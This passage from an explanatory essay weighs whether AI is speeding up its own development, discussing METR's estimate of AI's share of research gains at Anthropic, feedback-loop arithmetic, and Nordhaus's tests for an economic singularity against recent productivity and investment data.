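This is the best evidence so far of the kind needed, because METR also looked for the cause of the gain. Its estimate of 80% for AI's share is very uncertain, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Tadepalli's objection still applies, since it is that compute for experiments, not training, may explain much of the gain.

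The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. If training compute kept growing at its usual rate, all of AI's contribution had to come from better algorithms and data. Given the growth rates above, these would have had to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before, or nearly 20-fold a year instead of threefold. That is possible, but other explanations are worth taking seriously. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two that METR itself raises: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

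Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining. If each point adds 9% to research effort and the threshold is 15%, the strength of the loop is about 0.6, and an outside improvement of 1% eventually adds up to 2.5%. A loop too weak to sustain itself can therefore more than double the effect of new chips and staff, and Anthropic has been adding plenty of both. To tell whether the loop is self-sustaining, one would have to see whether the speed-up keeps growing after Anthropic starts adding them more slowly. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

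In August 2025, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and AI experts gave a 20% chance. The top of METR's range for Anthropic already reaches that level, but the middle does not.

### Nordhaus's tests for the economy

The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests of whether the wider economy is approaching explosive growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that computers can drive such growth only if they can easily replace other inputs. If they can, productivity growth should be rising, capital should be growing faster than output and taking a larger share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital. Households should also be spending a larger share of their money on information goods as those get cheaper. Most of these tests failed on the data he had,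 and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

Trammell and Korinek looked for similar signs in productivity data up to 2025 and found none. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. This is less than half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth.

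Output statistics may miss part of AI's benefit. When researchers asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots, the total was far more than AI companies earn from chatbots. But companies can't spend that extra value on chips, so it doesn't contribute to the feedback loop.

Investment looks more like an approaching singularity, with the world's stock of AI chips doubling about every seven months. In Nordhaus's model, though, capital accumulates because it is already producing more output. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still pay for most of the companies' spending because they expect profits later. If those expectations changed, companies would stop adding chips, whatever the state of the technology. Local opposition can also slow investment, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first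 three months of 2026.

The output loop could also start inside a single company long before it appears in national statistics. If a better model brings in more revenue and the company spends that money on chips, AI progress can speed up while the rest of the economy grows at 2% a year. Nordhaus's tests would not detect this, since even a very large AI company is a small part of the economy.
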